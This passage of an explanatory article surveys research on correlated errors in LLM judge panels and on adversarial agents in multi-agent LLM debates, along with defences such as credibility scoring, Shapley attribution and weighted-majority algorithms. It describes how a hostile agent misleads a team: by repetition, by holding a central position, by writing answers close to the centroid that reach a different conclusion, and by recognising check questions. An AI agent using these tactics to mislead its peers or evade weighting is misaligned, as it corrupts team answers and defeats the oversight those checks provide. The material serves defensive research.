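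Part of the correlation comes from difficult items, which people also get wrong together. Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the human labels, and these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. By the same formula, the correlation between people is about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39 on the same tasks.

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning, which helped several of Soumik's judges individually, raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

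A much larger panel did no better on this measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges gave 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same three human-labelled tasks. The count depends on what the panel is for, and the same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the full spread of human opinion.

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every member. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

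Choosing a panel's members carefully may help too. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so gains this small may shrink on new items.

### Separating quality from shared bias

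A statistical model can try to remove a shared bias from the scores afterwards. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each score as a mixture of quality and other influences that affect several judges at once, such as length or style. In simplified form, with one such influence, judge $j$'s score is

$$J_j = a_j Q + b_j C + e_j$$

where $Q$ is the answer's quality, $C$ is the shared influence, and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$ say how strongly the judge responds to each. If padding an answer raises $C$ by 2 and the judges' average $b_j$ is 0.5, padding adds one point to the average score, however many judges there are.

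CARE estimates $Q$ and $C$ from the pattern of scores, without correct labels. It first estimates which judges' scores still move together after accounting for all the other judges. It then separates links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. A second version, designed for yes/no verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and estimates the hidden factors from how the groups' verdicts coincide.

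Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, and one of its two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six classification and preference datasets. Its largest reduction in error, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. On that dataset, averaging the judges' scores was also much better than voting, and CARE improved on the average by about 9%. The choice of version matters too, since on one preference dataset the first was right 54.3% of the time, the second 69.5%, and a majority vote 62.6%.

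CARE can also make a panel harder to fool. When an answer consisted only of the word "Solution", a majority vote accepted it as correct 55.8% of the time and CARE 37.1%. When the answer was only "Thought process:", the rate fell from 67.4% with a majority vote to zero with CARE.

CARE depends on quality being the strongest influence that the judges share. If length influences them more, CARE could treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores follow length most closely. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality when this is a risk.

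### Pulling judges towards their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use the judges' average opinion to correct each judge separately. Ten models answered the same questions and judged one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produced its own set of Elo ratings. After each comparison, the standard rule updates model $i$'s rating by

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(r - p)$$

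where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the change. With $K$ = 32, a win over an equally rated model adds 32 × (1 - 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to adjust $K$ and $r$ for each comparison. The network bases the adjustments on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, since similarity to the judge's answer may signal self-preference. If the network set $K$ to 10 and $r$ to 0.6, the same win would add only one point. The network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' standard ratings, so it needs no human labels.

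On 100 new questions with human labels, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised the average correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores from 0.65 to 0.81. Averaging the unadjusted scores of all ten judges gave a higher correlation, 0.89.

Judges that agree more with each other are not necessarily more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 measured without any correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

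The UDA paper also acknowledges that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose four of five judges rate a wordy model too high, by 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and the fifth rates it 20 points too low. Their average error is +40. If every judge moves to the average, the total size of their errors falls from 240 points to 200, so the panel looks less biased. But the judge that was closest to the truth is now off by 40 points instead of 20, and all five judges now overrate the wordy model.

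Voting has the same weakness. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. If those four chose a wrong answer because it had headings, and the fifth chose the correct one in plain prose, the wrong answer would win by four votes to one. The fifth judge could change the result only if its vote counted for more than the other four combined. Justifying that weight would take evidence from outside the vote, such as a record of how often each judge had been right on questions with known answers, because measuring reliability by consensus would make the fifth judge look the least reliable.

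Kohli weighted judges by such a record, which raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so their weights could not differ much, and the judges often made the same mistakes. Unequal weights can help more when some voters are much less reliable than others, as in a team where one member is trying to make the rest fail.

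## How can hostile agents mislead a team, and when can weighting stop them?

Hostile agents can mislead a team by outvoting its honest members or by persuading them to change their answers. In tests published in 2024 and 2026, a single persuasive agent cut a team's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Giving some agents more weight than others can limit both kinds of damage, even when most of the team is hostile. But the system needs some evidence of who is right besides the agents' own answers.

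### From separate answers to a team answer

Most teams in this research start by having each agent answer the question alone. The agents then read one another's answers and reasoning, and each may revise its own. After a set number of these rounds, an aggregation rule such as a majority vote combines the answers into one. In some teams, a coordinator model instead reads all the answers and writes the final one.

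Suppose five agents must decide by vote whether a contract allows early cancellation, and the correct answer is yes. Honest agents try to answer correctly, though they may fail, while adversarial agents try to make the team say no. Three adversarial agents can win three to two by voting no. A single adversarial agent needs two of the four honest agents to vote no as well, whether it persuades them or they make the mistake on their own. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) warns that when honest agents are in the minority, the others may outvote or manipulate them.

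### What one adversary can do

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with three agents, three rounds and a majority vote. One agent received a wrong answer and argued for it throughout. Accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40% on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell by 10% to 40% and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

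Part of such a drop in accuracy occurs even if the adversary persuades no one, because it takes the place of an honest voter. If three honest agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If an agent that is always wrong replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining honest agents are, which happens 64% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

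Amayuelas and colleagues compared the first and last rounds, with the adversary present in both, to see the effect of the discussion itself. Teams of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o teams ranged from losing 6 points to gaining 9, and their agreement with the adversary fell. Most of the damage to the GPT-4o teams therefore probably came from the lost vote.

Agents can change their answers without being persuaded. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents questions on which they disagreed. When the agents reconsidered alone, 37% of their answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer once the agents could see the others' choices. Some of these switches corrected a mistake and others introduced one. Discussion can also hurt a team with no adversary in it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*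 describes models that moved from correct to incorrect answers after reading others' reasoning, even in teams where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

### Ability and repetition

A more capable adversary does more damage, at least at first. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of three honest copies of a model with a team of two copies and a hostile outside model. With the hostile model, the share of correct answers that turned wrong after one exchange rose by an average of 10.2 points across six pairings where the outsider was better at the task than its listeners, and by 0.4 points across three where it was worse. The increase reached 24.6 points in one pairing.

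The same ability makes an honest outsider valuable. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three Llama 3.1 70B agents ended with 42% accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems. When GPT-OSS 120B replaced one of them, the honest agents ended with 71% accuracy if the newcomer was honest and 22% if it was hostile. The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1. Adding a stronger model can therefore greatly reduce a team's accuracy if that model is hostile.

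An adversary doesn't have to be stronger than the agents it misleads, because it can keep repeating its answer. In the same study, some questions were answered correctly by all the honest agents at the start. A hostile copy of Llama raised the share of these on which at least one honest agent had lost the correct answer by the end of the discussion from 13.6% to 30.8%. A hostile copy of GPT-4.1 barely changed the figure for its own team on the same problems (8.7% without it and 9.1% with it).

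Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain the effect of repetition with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In simplified form, an honest agent's confidence in the correct answer after each round is

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma\, b_i(0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_j w_j\, b_j(t)$$

Here $b_i(0)$ is the agent's confidence before the discussion, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it holds to that first opinion. The sum is the team's weighted average confidence, where agent $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the weights add up to 1.

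Suppose four honest agents start out certain of the correct answer, one adversary gives it zero probability, and all five have a weight of 0.2. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, one exchange lowers each honest agent's confidence to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. In the next round, it falls to 0.69 because the honest agents hear one another's reduced confidence as well as the adversary's. It eventually settles at 0.36, so all four end up believing the correct answer is probably wrong.

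Three defences raise the final confidence in the model. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 brings it to 0.56, so the correct answer survives, but stubborn agents are also slower to accept a genuine correction. With $\gamma$ kept at 0.1, cutting the adversary's weight from 0.2 to 0.05 raises confidence to 0.69, and doubling the team to ten, with one adversary and equal weights, raises it to 0.53.

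Abedini and colleagues had six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, report their confidence in each possible answer over ten rounds. The full version of the equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. Fitted only to the earlier rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. The agents don't calculate their confidence this way, but their conversations produce much the same pattern.

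### Position in the team

The damage an adversary does also depends on who reads its messages. Abedini and colleagues tested teams of six on questions that the honest agents all got right when no adversary was present. The share of honest agents that started with the correct answer but finished with a wrong one averaged 0.65 when the adversary was at the centre of the team and the others could communicate only through it. The share averaged 0.33 when all the agents could talk to one another, and 0.24 when the adversary was at the edge and an honest agent was at the centre.

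Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that one faulty agent reduced performance least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. (The paper's conclusion instead gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, one for each of its two ways of introducing errors.) Performance fell most on programming tasks, by 22.6%.

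These results are compatible because the faulty agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams was a subordinate, not the agent that made the final decision. In two other systems, they found that corrupting the agent that assigned work lowered programming scores more than corrupting the agent that did the work. A trustworthy central agent protects a team, but a hostile one does more harm than it could in any other position. Credibility scoring that uses a coordinator assumes that the coordinator is trustworthy.

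### Defences that leave the votes equal

Simpler defences do not work reliably. Amayuelas and colleagues warned the honest agents that an adversary might be present, but this helped only some models. Extending the discussion to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer rarely switched back.

The evidence on adding honest agents is mixed. Amayuelas and colleagues found that larger teams were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy during the discussion as smaller ones. Kraidia and colleagues also found that extra agents were not a reliable defence. Abedini and colleagues found that growing the team from four agents to eight generally reduced the number of honest agents that switched to a wrong answer, though an adversary at the centre kept much of its advantage. They tested newer models and more than one team structure, so their result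 is the better guide to current systems.

Checking the work can be very effective when errors are easy to find. Huang and colleagues told each agent to challenge the others' output and added an inspector that corrected messages before they were delivered. In one programming team, a faulty agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two checks raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This defence depends on the checkers being honest and able to spot the error.

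Adding an honest agent built on a different model can help even after an adversary has joined the team. Nilayam and colleagues kept the hostile Llama agent and replaced one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest GPT-OSS 120B. The share of questions on which an honest agent gave up a correct answer fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. Some of that drop may be because the second figure includes GPT-OSS, a stronger model that may be harder to mislead than the Llama agent it replaced.

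### Why votes alone are not enough

If every agent's vote counts equally, no defence can stop a majority of adversaries that choose the same wrong answer. Three such adversaries will always outvote two honest agents, however accurate those two are. If the three chose different wrong answers, two honest agents that both chose the correct one would win. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so the adversaries agree without having to coordinate.

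Unequal weights can let an honest minority outvote a hostile majority. Two honest votes beat three hostile ones if each honest agent counts for more than one and a half times as much as each adversary. However, it is hard to know which agents deserve the extra weight.

If agents 1 and 2 say yes and agents 3, 4 and 5 say no, the correct answer could be yes and the three agents saying no hostile, or the correct answer could be no and the two agents saying yes hostile. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

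A longer record doesn't help a team tell a hostile majority from an honest one. Over 100 questions, hostile agents can agree with each other as often as honest agents would, and even stage occasional disagreements. Reading the agents' arguments doesn't help either if the false ones are as convincing as the true ones. Weighting agents by how often they agree with the majority would make the problem worse, as it would with judges that share a bias.

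In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) describe the same problem in statistics. If half of a dataset is fake, the fake half can look exactly like the real half except for its average, so nobody can tell from the data which average is true.

One solution is to assume a limit on the number of adversaries. If at most two of the five agents can be hostile and honest agents never make mistakes, the majority in a three-to-two vote is correct. Byzantine consensus, a family of methods from distributed computing, relies on such limits. Without such a limit, the system needs information from outside the vote, such as an answer key, a software test or a person who checks some of the answers.

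### How a few checked answers help

Charikar and colleagues show that a small amount of verified data can be enough. An algorithm first reduces the untrusted data to a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. It then uses the verified data to pick one, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose a team splits into two camps that give opposite answers to every yes/no question, with the honest camp right 80% of the time and the hostile camp 20%. On ten test questions with known answers, the honest camp would score higher about 97% of the time. The test questions must look like ordinary ones, since an adversary that recognised them could answer them correctly and mislead the team on the rest.

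*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves a related result for people who rate one another's work online. Only some raters are reliable, and the others may behave in any way. A manager who checks some of the items can still select nearly all the good ones and few bad ones. The number of checks does not grow with the number of raters or items, but each rater must do more work when fewer are reliable. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that guarantees are also possible for a type of classification problem when most workers are hostile and the rest make random errors.

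### Weights when accuracy is known

If the system knows how accurate each agent is, it can calculate the best weights. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ on yes/no questions, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the agents' errors are independent. The agent's weight should then be

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weights follow from the rules of probability. A yes from an agent that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the votes are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote's weight is the logarithm of its factor, and the system chooses the side with the larger total weight.

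An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of +1.39. One that is right half the time gets 0, because its vote carries no information. One that is right 20% of the time gets -1.39, so its "no" counts as evidence for "yes".

If two agents are right 80% of the time and three hostile agents are right 20% of the time, an equal vote is right only 34.6% of the time. The weights above count the hostile agents' votes in reverse, which makes the team right 94.2% of the time, as if all five agents were right 80% of the time. If the system gave the hostile agents a weight of zero and settled ties at random, the team would be right 80% of the time. Credibility scores run from 0 to 1, so a system that uses them as weights can ignore an agent but can't count its vote in reverse.

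Reversing a vote works best when there are only two possible answers. If an agent that is usually wrong picks B out of five options, its vote counts against B but doesn't show which of the other four is correct.

The formula also assumes that agents make errors independently. If the three hostile agents always vote the same way, they provide only as much evidence as one vote, but the formula counts that vote three times, for a total weight of 4.16 against 2.77 for the two honest agents. The reversed hostile vote would then decide every question, and the team would be right 80% of the time. Counting the group once, with a weight of -1.39, would raise this to 89.6%. Shared errors also limit panels of LLM judges, where nine votes provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

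### Weights inside the discussion

The system has to estimate each agent's accuracy. Abedini and colleagues had the agents answer ten warm-up questions with known answers, then set each agent's weight to its accuracy squared. An agent with eight correct answers got a weight of 0.64, and one with none got zero. They attached these weights to the messages agents read and told the agents to rely on the weights when revising their answers. This limits hostile agents' ability to persuade the others as well as to outvote them.

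Another experiment started with equal weights and updated them after a random 20% of the questions. The table shows the share of honest agents that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the team included a stubborn, persuasive adversary.

| Model | No weights | Warm-up weights | Occasional updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
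| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Warm-up weights helped all five models and brought the share down to 0.03 or less for three of them. Occasional updates helped four models but made MiniMax M2.5 worse. The warm-up result assumes that the adversary answers the warm-up questions as badly as it answers the rest.

### A guarantee that survives a hostile majority

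The randomised weighted majority algorithm, from work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, doesn't require agents to have independent errors or fixed accuracies. Every agent starts with a weight of 1. In each round the system picks one agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its answer. It then checks every answer and multiplies the weight of each agent that was wrong by $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how fast the weights change.

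With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, each mistake removes a quarter of an agent's weight. Suppose three of five agents are always wrong and the other two are always right. The chance of choosing a wrong agent starts at 60% and falls to 53% after one round, 26% after five and 8% after ten.

The guarantee compares the system with its best agent. If there are $n$ agents, the best one makes $m$ mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2, then

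$$\text{expected mistakes} \le (1+\varepsilon)m + \frac{\ln n}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof tracks the total weight of all the agents. Whenever the system is likely to be wrong, much of the weight belongs to agents that are wrong, so the total shrinks quickly. But it can never fall below the weight of the best agent, which is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If $F_t$ is the share of the weight on wrong agents in round $t$, it is also the chance that the system makes a mistake in that round. The total starts at $n$ and shrinks by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon F_t$ each round, so

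$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le n\prod_t (1-\varepsilon F_t) \le n\, e^{-\varepsilon \sum_t F_t}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a bound on $\sum_t F_t$, the expected number of mistakes. The inequality $-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ then simplifies this bound to the form above.

Suppose the best of five agents makes 20 mistakes in 100 rounds. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, the bound is 1.25 × 20 + ln(5)/0.25, or about 31 mistakes. This holds however many of the other four are hostile, even if they coordinate or change their behaviour, as long as they can't predict which agent the system will pick. An equal vote could be wrong in all 100 rounds if three agents colluded. Adding adversaries raises the bound slowly, and with 1,000 agents, 999 of them hostile, it would be about 53.

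The bound is useful only if at least one agent is good, and the adversaries can persuade that agent to give wrong answers too. If they raised the best agent's mistakes from 20 to 50, the bound would rise to about 69. Using the answers that agents give before the discussion avoids this, but loses any corrections the discussion would have produced. Abedini and colleagues use only these first answers to set their weights.

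The guarantee also requires the system to find out, after every round, whether each agent was right or wrong. Knowing only that the team's answer was wrong doesn't show which agents to penalise. On a test, an answer key would show which agents were wrong, but a team in ordinary use rarely has one. The guarantee doesn't apply to credibility scoring, because that method gives the team's answer a single reward and estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer.

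## How does credibility scoring work?

Credibility scoring changes each agent's weight after every question, based on how good the team's answer was and how much the agent influenced it. The method does not grade each agent's own answer separately. An agent that leads the team to a wrong answer loses weight, so the method can penalise an adversary for persuading others. However, an influential adversary can also gain weight when the team succeeds.

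Ebrahimi and colleagues posted the best-known version of credibility scoring in May 2025 and presented it at a conference that December. Their main experiments use a team of five agents, two honest and three adversarial.

### One round

The system repeats the same six steps for each question:

1. Each agent drafts an answer alone.
2. The system picks pairs of agents at random. The agents in each pair read each other's answers and may revise their own.
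3. An aggregator combines the agents' answers into one team answer, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility scores.
4. An LLM judge grades the team answer from -1 to 1. This grade is the reward.
5. Each agent receives a contribution score, its estimated share of the influence on the team answer. The shares add up to 1.
6. The system uses the reward and the contribution scores to update the credibility scores for the next question.

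In step 2, the system draws six links from the ten possible pairs, with repeats allowed. This gives about 4.7 different links on average, and each agent has about a 5% chance of being left out of the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that changing the links for every question gives all agents an equal chance to take part, which makes the scores more accurate. They also test a team whose agents never communicate and a chain in which agents, ordered by credibility, talk only to their neighbours.

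The reward in step 4 supplies the outside evidence that a team needs against a hostile majority. For mathematics, the judge receives the question, a reference solution and the team's solution, and returns a single nonzero number with no explanation. Learning credibility scores this way requires questions with known answers. Open-ended research questions have no single correct answer, so the judge has to assess quality itself.

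### Two ways to combine the answers

One aggregator works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. It averages the agents' embeddings, weighted by credibility, to find a central point called the centroid:

$$\vec{x}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CrS}_i\,\vec{v}(o_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $\text{CrS}_i$ is agent $i$'s credibility score, and $\vec{v}(o_i)$ is the embedding of its answer. The team answer is the individual answer whose embedding is closest to the centroid by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Doubling every credibility score therefore doesn't change the team answer, which depends only on the ratios between scores.

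With two possible answers, this works like a weighted vote. Suppose "yes" has the embedding (1, 0) and "no" has (0, 1). If two honest agents with scores of 0.6 say yes and three adversaries with scores of 0.3 say no, the weighted sum is (1.2, 0.9), which is closer to "yes", so the honest agents' answer wins.

With more answers, the most credible agent can lose to one whose answer lies between the others. Suppose agent A has a score of 0.6 and its answer has the embedding (1, 0). Agents B and C each have a score of 0.3, and their answers have the embeddings (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum of the embeddings is (0.78, 0.54). Its cosine similarity is 0.82 to A's answer, 0.57 to B's and 0.95 to C's, so C wins even though its score is half of A's. An adversary could try to exploit this by writing an answer that resembles everyone else's but reaches a different conclusion.

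The other aggregator is a coordinator that sees the credibility scores as well as the agents' answers. It can combine parts of several answers or write one that no agent gave. It follows no formula, so nobody can calculate in advance how much weight it will give a score of 0.6 relative to one of 0.4. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same small models for both agents and coordinators.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

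When agents don't communicate, the system can calculate their contributions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It considers every order in which the agents could join the team and averages how much the reward changes when a given agent joins. For agent $i$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[R(P_\pi \cup \{i\}) - R(P_\pi)\right]$$

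Here $\pi$ runs through the $N!$ joining orders (six for three agents), $P_\pi$ is the group of agents that join before $i$ in that order, and $R$ is the reward for the answer a group would give.

Suppose agents A and B, with credibility scores of 0.6 and 0.4, give the correct answer, and agent C, with a score of 0.5, gives a wrong one. The answer with the larger total score wins, so the correct answer wins by 1.0 to 0.5. A team with no agents earns 0.

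| Agents present | Weight for the correct answer | Weight for the wrong answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | -1 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | -1 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A joins first in a third of the orders and raises the reward from 0 to 1. In a sixth of the orders it joins B alone and changes nothing. In another sixth it joins C alone, raising the reward from -1 to 1, and in the remaining third it joins B and C, with the same effect. A's Shapley value is therefore

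$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The same calculation gives 1/3 for B and -2/3 for C. A earns more than B because it can outweigh C on its own. The three values add up to 1, the reward for the full team.

Shapley values add up to the change in reward between no team and the full team, so after a failure they add up to -1. Suppose C's score is 0.6 and the scores of A and B are 0.3 and 0.2, so the wrong answer wins. The Shapley values are then 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and -5/3 for C. Contribution scores should add up to 1, so these values need to be rescaled. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) turns Shapley values into shares by dividing them by the team's reward. The paper applies this only to successful rounds, but the same division after the failure gives shares of -1/3 for A, -1/3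 for B and 5/3 for C.

The division matters because the update multiplies each share by the reward, which is -1 here. This turns the shares back into 1/3, 1/3 and -5/3, so the honest agents gain credibility and C loses it. Without the division, C would gain credibility. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that contributions add up to 1, but their Shapley formula doesn't include the division.

### When the agents talk

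The number of groups doubles with every added agent. Five agents form 31 groups and ten form 1,023. This growth is manageable for a small team whose members work separately, because the centroid method always returns one of the agents' own answers. With five agents, grading each answer once gives the reward for all 31 groups.

When agents talk to each other, removing one can change what the others write. Finding each group's reward would therefore require a new conversation and a new team answer from a coordinator. With five agents, this would take up to 31 conversations per question.

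Replaying only part of the conversation takes less computation. Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose keeping the original messages until the removed agent first speaks, then having the remaining agents write the rest. Another shortcut is to remove one agent at a time. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes C3, a method that uses this approach to estimate responsibility for individual messages.

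Removing one agent at a time needs far fewer replays but can miss harm. In the successful example above, removing A would lower the reward by 2, while removing B or C would change nothing. C would get a contribution of zero even though it would have defeated B if A had been absent.

Ebrahimi and colleagues instead have an LLM judge estimate the contributions. The judge reads the question, the message log, each agent's answer and the team answer. The researchers prompt it to count both direct contributions to the team answer and indirect ones made by influencing other agents. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each agent, and the numbers sum to 1. The agents never see these numbers, which makes it harder for them to adapt their behaviour to the scoring.

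Credibility scoring takes one call to the judge, plus another to grade the team's answer. If the log is too long, the system first compresses it, which may remove details that the judge needs.

The judge's estimate also contains less information than a Shapley value. A Shapley value can be negative, which shows that an agent worked against the result, as C did in the successful round. The judge can't give a share below zero, so its estimate can show that C had little influence but not that C worked against the result.

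### High contribution, low credibility

A contribution score measures how much an agent influenced one answer, for better or worse. A credibility score builds up over many rounds and is meant to show whether the agent's influence tends to help. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the distinction in their conference slides as "magnitude vs. direction".

Suppose an adversary persuades three other agents that a contract forbids early cancellation, and the team gives that wrong answer. The adversary might receive a contribution score of 0.6 because it shaped most of the result. The reward is -1, so the adversary loses the most credibility because it contributed the most. If it had persuaded the team of the correct answer, the same contribution would have raised its credibility.

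The reward applies to the whole team, so every agent's influence counts as helpful in a successful round and harmful in a failed one. An honest agent that argued for the correct answer but lost can avoid blame only if the judge assigns it a small share of the influence.

### The published update rule

The paper gives this formula for updating the scores:

$$\text{CrS}_{\text{new}} = \text{CrS}_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \eta \times \text{CSc} \times r)$$

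Here CSc is the contribution score, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how fast scores change. The learning rate is 0.1 in the slides, so an agent with a contribution of 0.4 and a reward of -1 loses 4% of its score.

The paper suggests a starting score of 0.5, while the slides start every agent at $1/N$, or 0.2 in a team of five. The choice doesn't affect the centroid method, which depends only on ratios, but it changes the numbers a coordinator sees. The slides' plots of the scores have a scale from 0.25 to 0.60, which fits a start of 0.5 but not 0.2.

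Under the published formula, no agent's score can rise after a failed round if contributions are zero or positive. Yet some scores do rise in the paper's two worked examples, both of which have a reward of -1. These increases fit a centred rule, which subtracts an equal share from each contribution:

$$\text{CrS}_{\text{new}} = \text{CrS}_{\text{old}} \times \left[1 + \eta\left(\text{CSc} - \frac{1}{N}\right) r\right]$$

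In a team of five, an agent with a contribution of 0.2 keeps its score. After a failure, agents with contributions below 0.2 gain credibility and those above it lose credibility. The table compares the results of this rule with the scores from one of the examples, using $\eta$ = 0.1. The last column shows the scores from the published formula after all five are multiplied by the same number to restore their original total.

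| Agent | CSc | Old score | New score in the paper | Published rule | Centred rule | Published rule, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.4841 | 0.4940 | 0.4841 | 0.4938 | 0.4940 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.3613 | 0.3686 | 0.3613 | 0.3685 | 0.3687 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.4034 | 0.3951 | 0.3873 | 0.3953 | 0.3952 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.4561 | 0.4468 | 0.4379 | 0.4470 | 0.4468 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.5139 | 0.5139 | 0.5036 | 0.5139 | 0.5140 |

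The centred rule comes within 0.0002 of every score and the rescaled rule within 0.0001. In the other example, both come within 0.0001. The system therefore probably used one of these rules or something very similar, but this is an inference from ten numbers. Neither example includes a successful round, so we can't tell from them how the system handled one.

The source code could settle the question, and Ebrahimi and colleagues say it is in the paper's supplementary material. The project's website, University of Illinois Chicago's *Trustworthy LLMs and LLM Agents*, describes the system but lists no code.

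The rules differ little for the centroid method. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratios between scores unchanged, so the published rule and its rescaled version always give the same answer. When $\eta$ is small, the centred rule changes these ratios by almost the same amount as the published rule.

The difference matters more to a coordinator, which sees the scores themselves. Under the published rule, every agent with a positive contribution loses credibility when the team fails, and agents' scores can exceed the intended maximum of 1 if the team keeps succeeding. If five agents start at 0.5 and contribute equally, with a reward of 1 in every round, their scores would pass that maximum after 36 rounds unless the code caps them. Under the centred rule, their scores would stay at 0.5.

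### How two honest agents can outweigh three adversaries

Suppose two honest agents and three adversaries all start at 0.5, and the team fails every round with a reward of -1. The judge gives each adversary a contribution of 0.25 and each honest agent 0.125. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the centred rule multiplies the scores after each round by

$$\text{honest: } 1 + 0.1(0.125 - 0.2)(-1) = 1.0075$$

$$\text{adversarial: } 1 + 0.1(0.25 - 0.2)(-1) = 0.995$$

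After one round, each honest agent has a score of about 0.504 and each adversary about 0.498. The adversaries still have more combined weight, but their lead shrinks with every failure.

| Failed rounds | Each honest agent | Each adversary | Honest total | Adversarial total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.476 | 1.078 | 1.427 |
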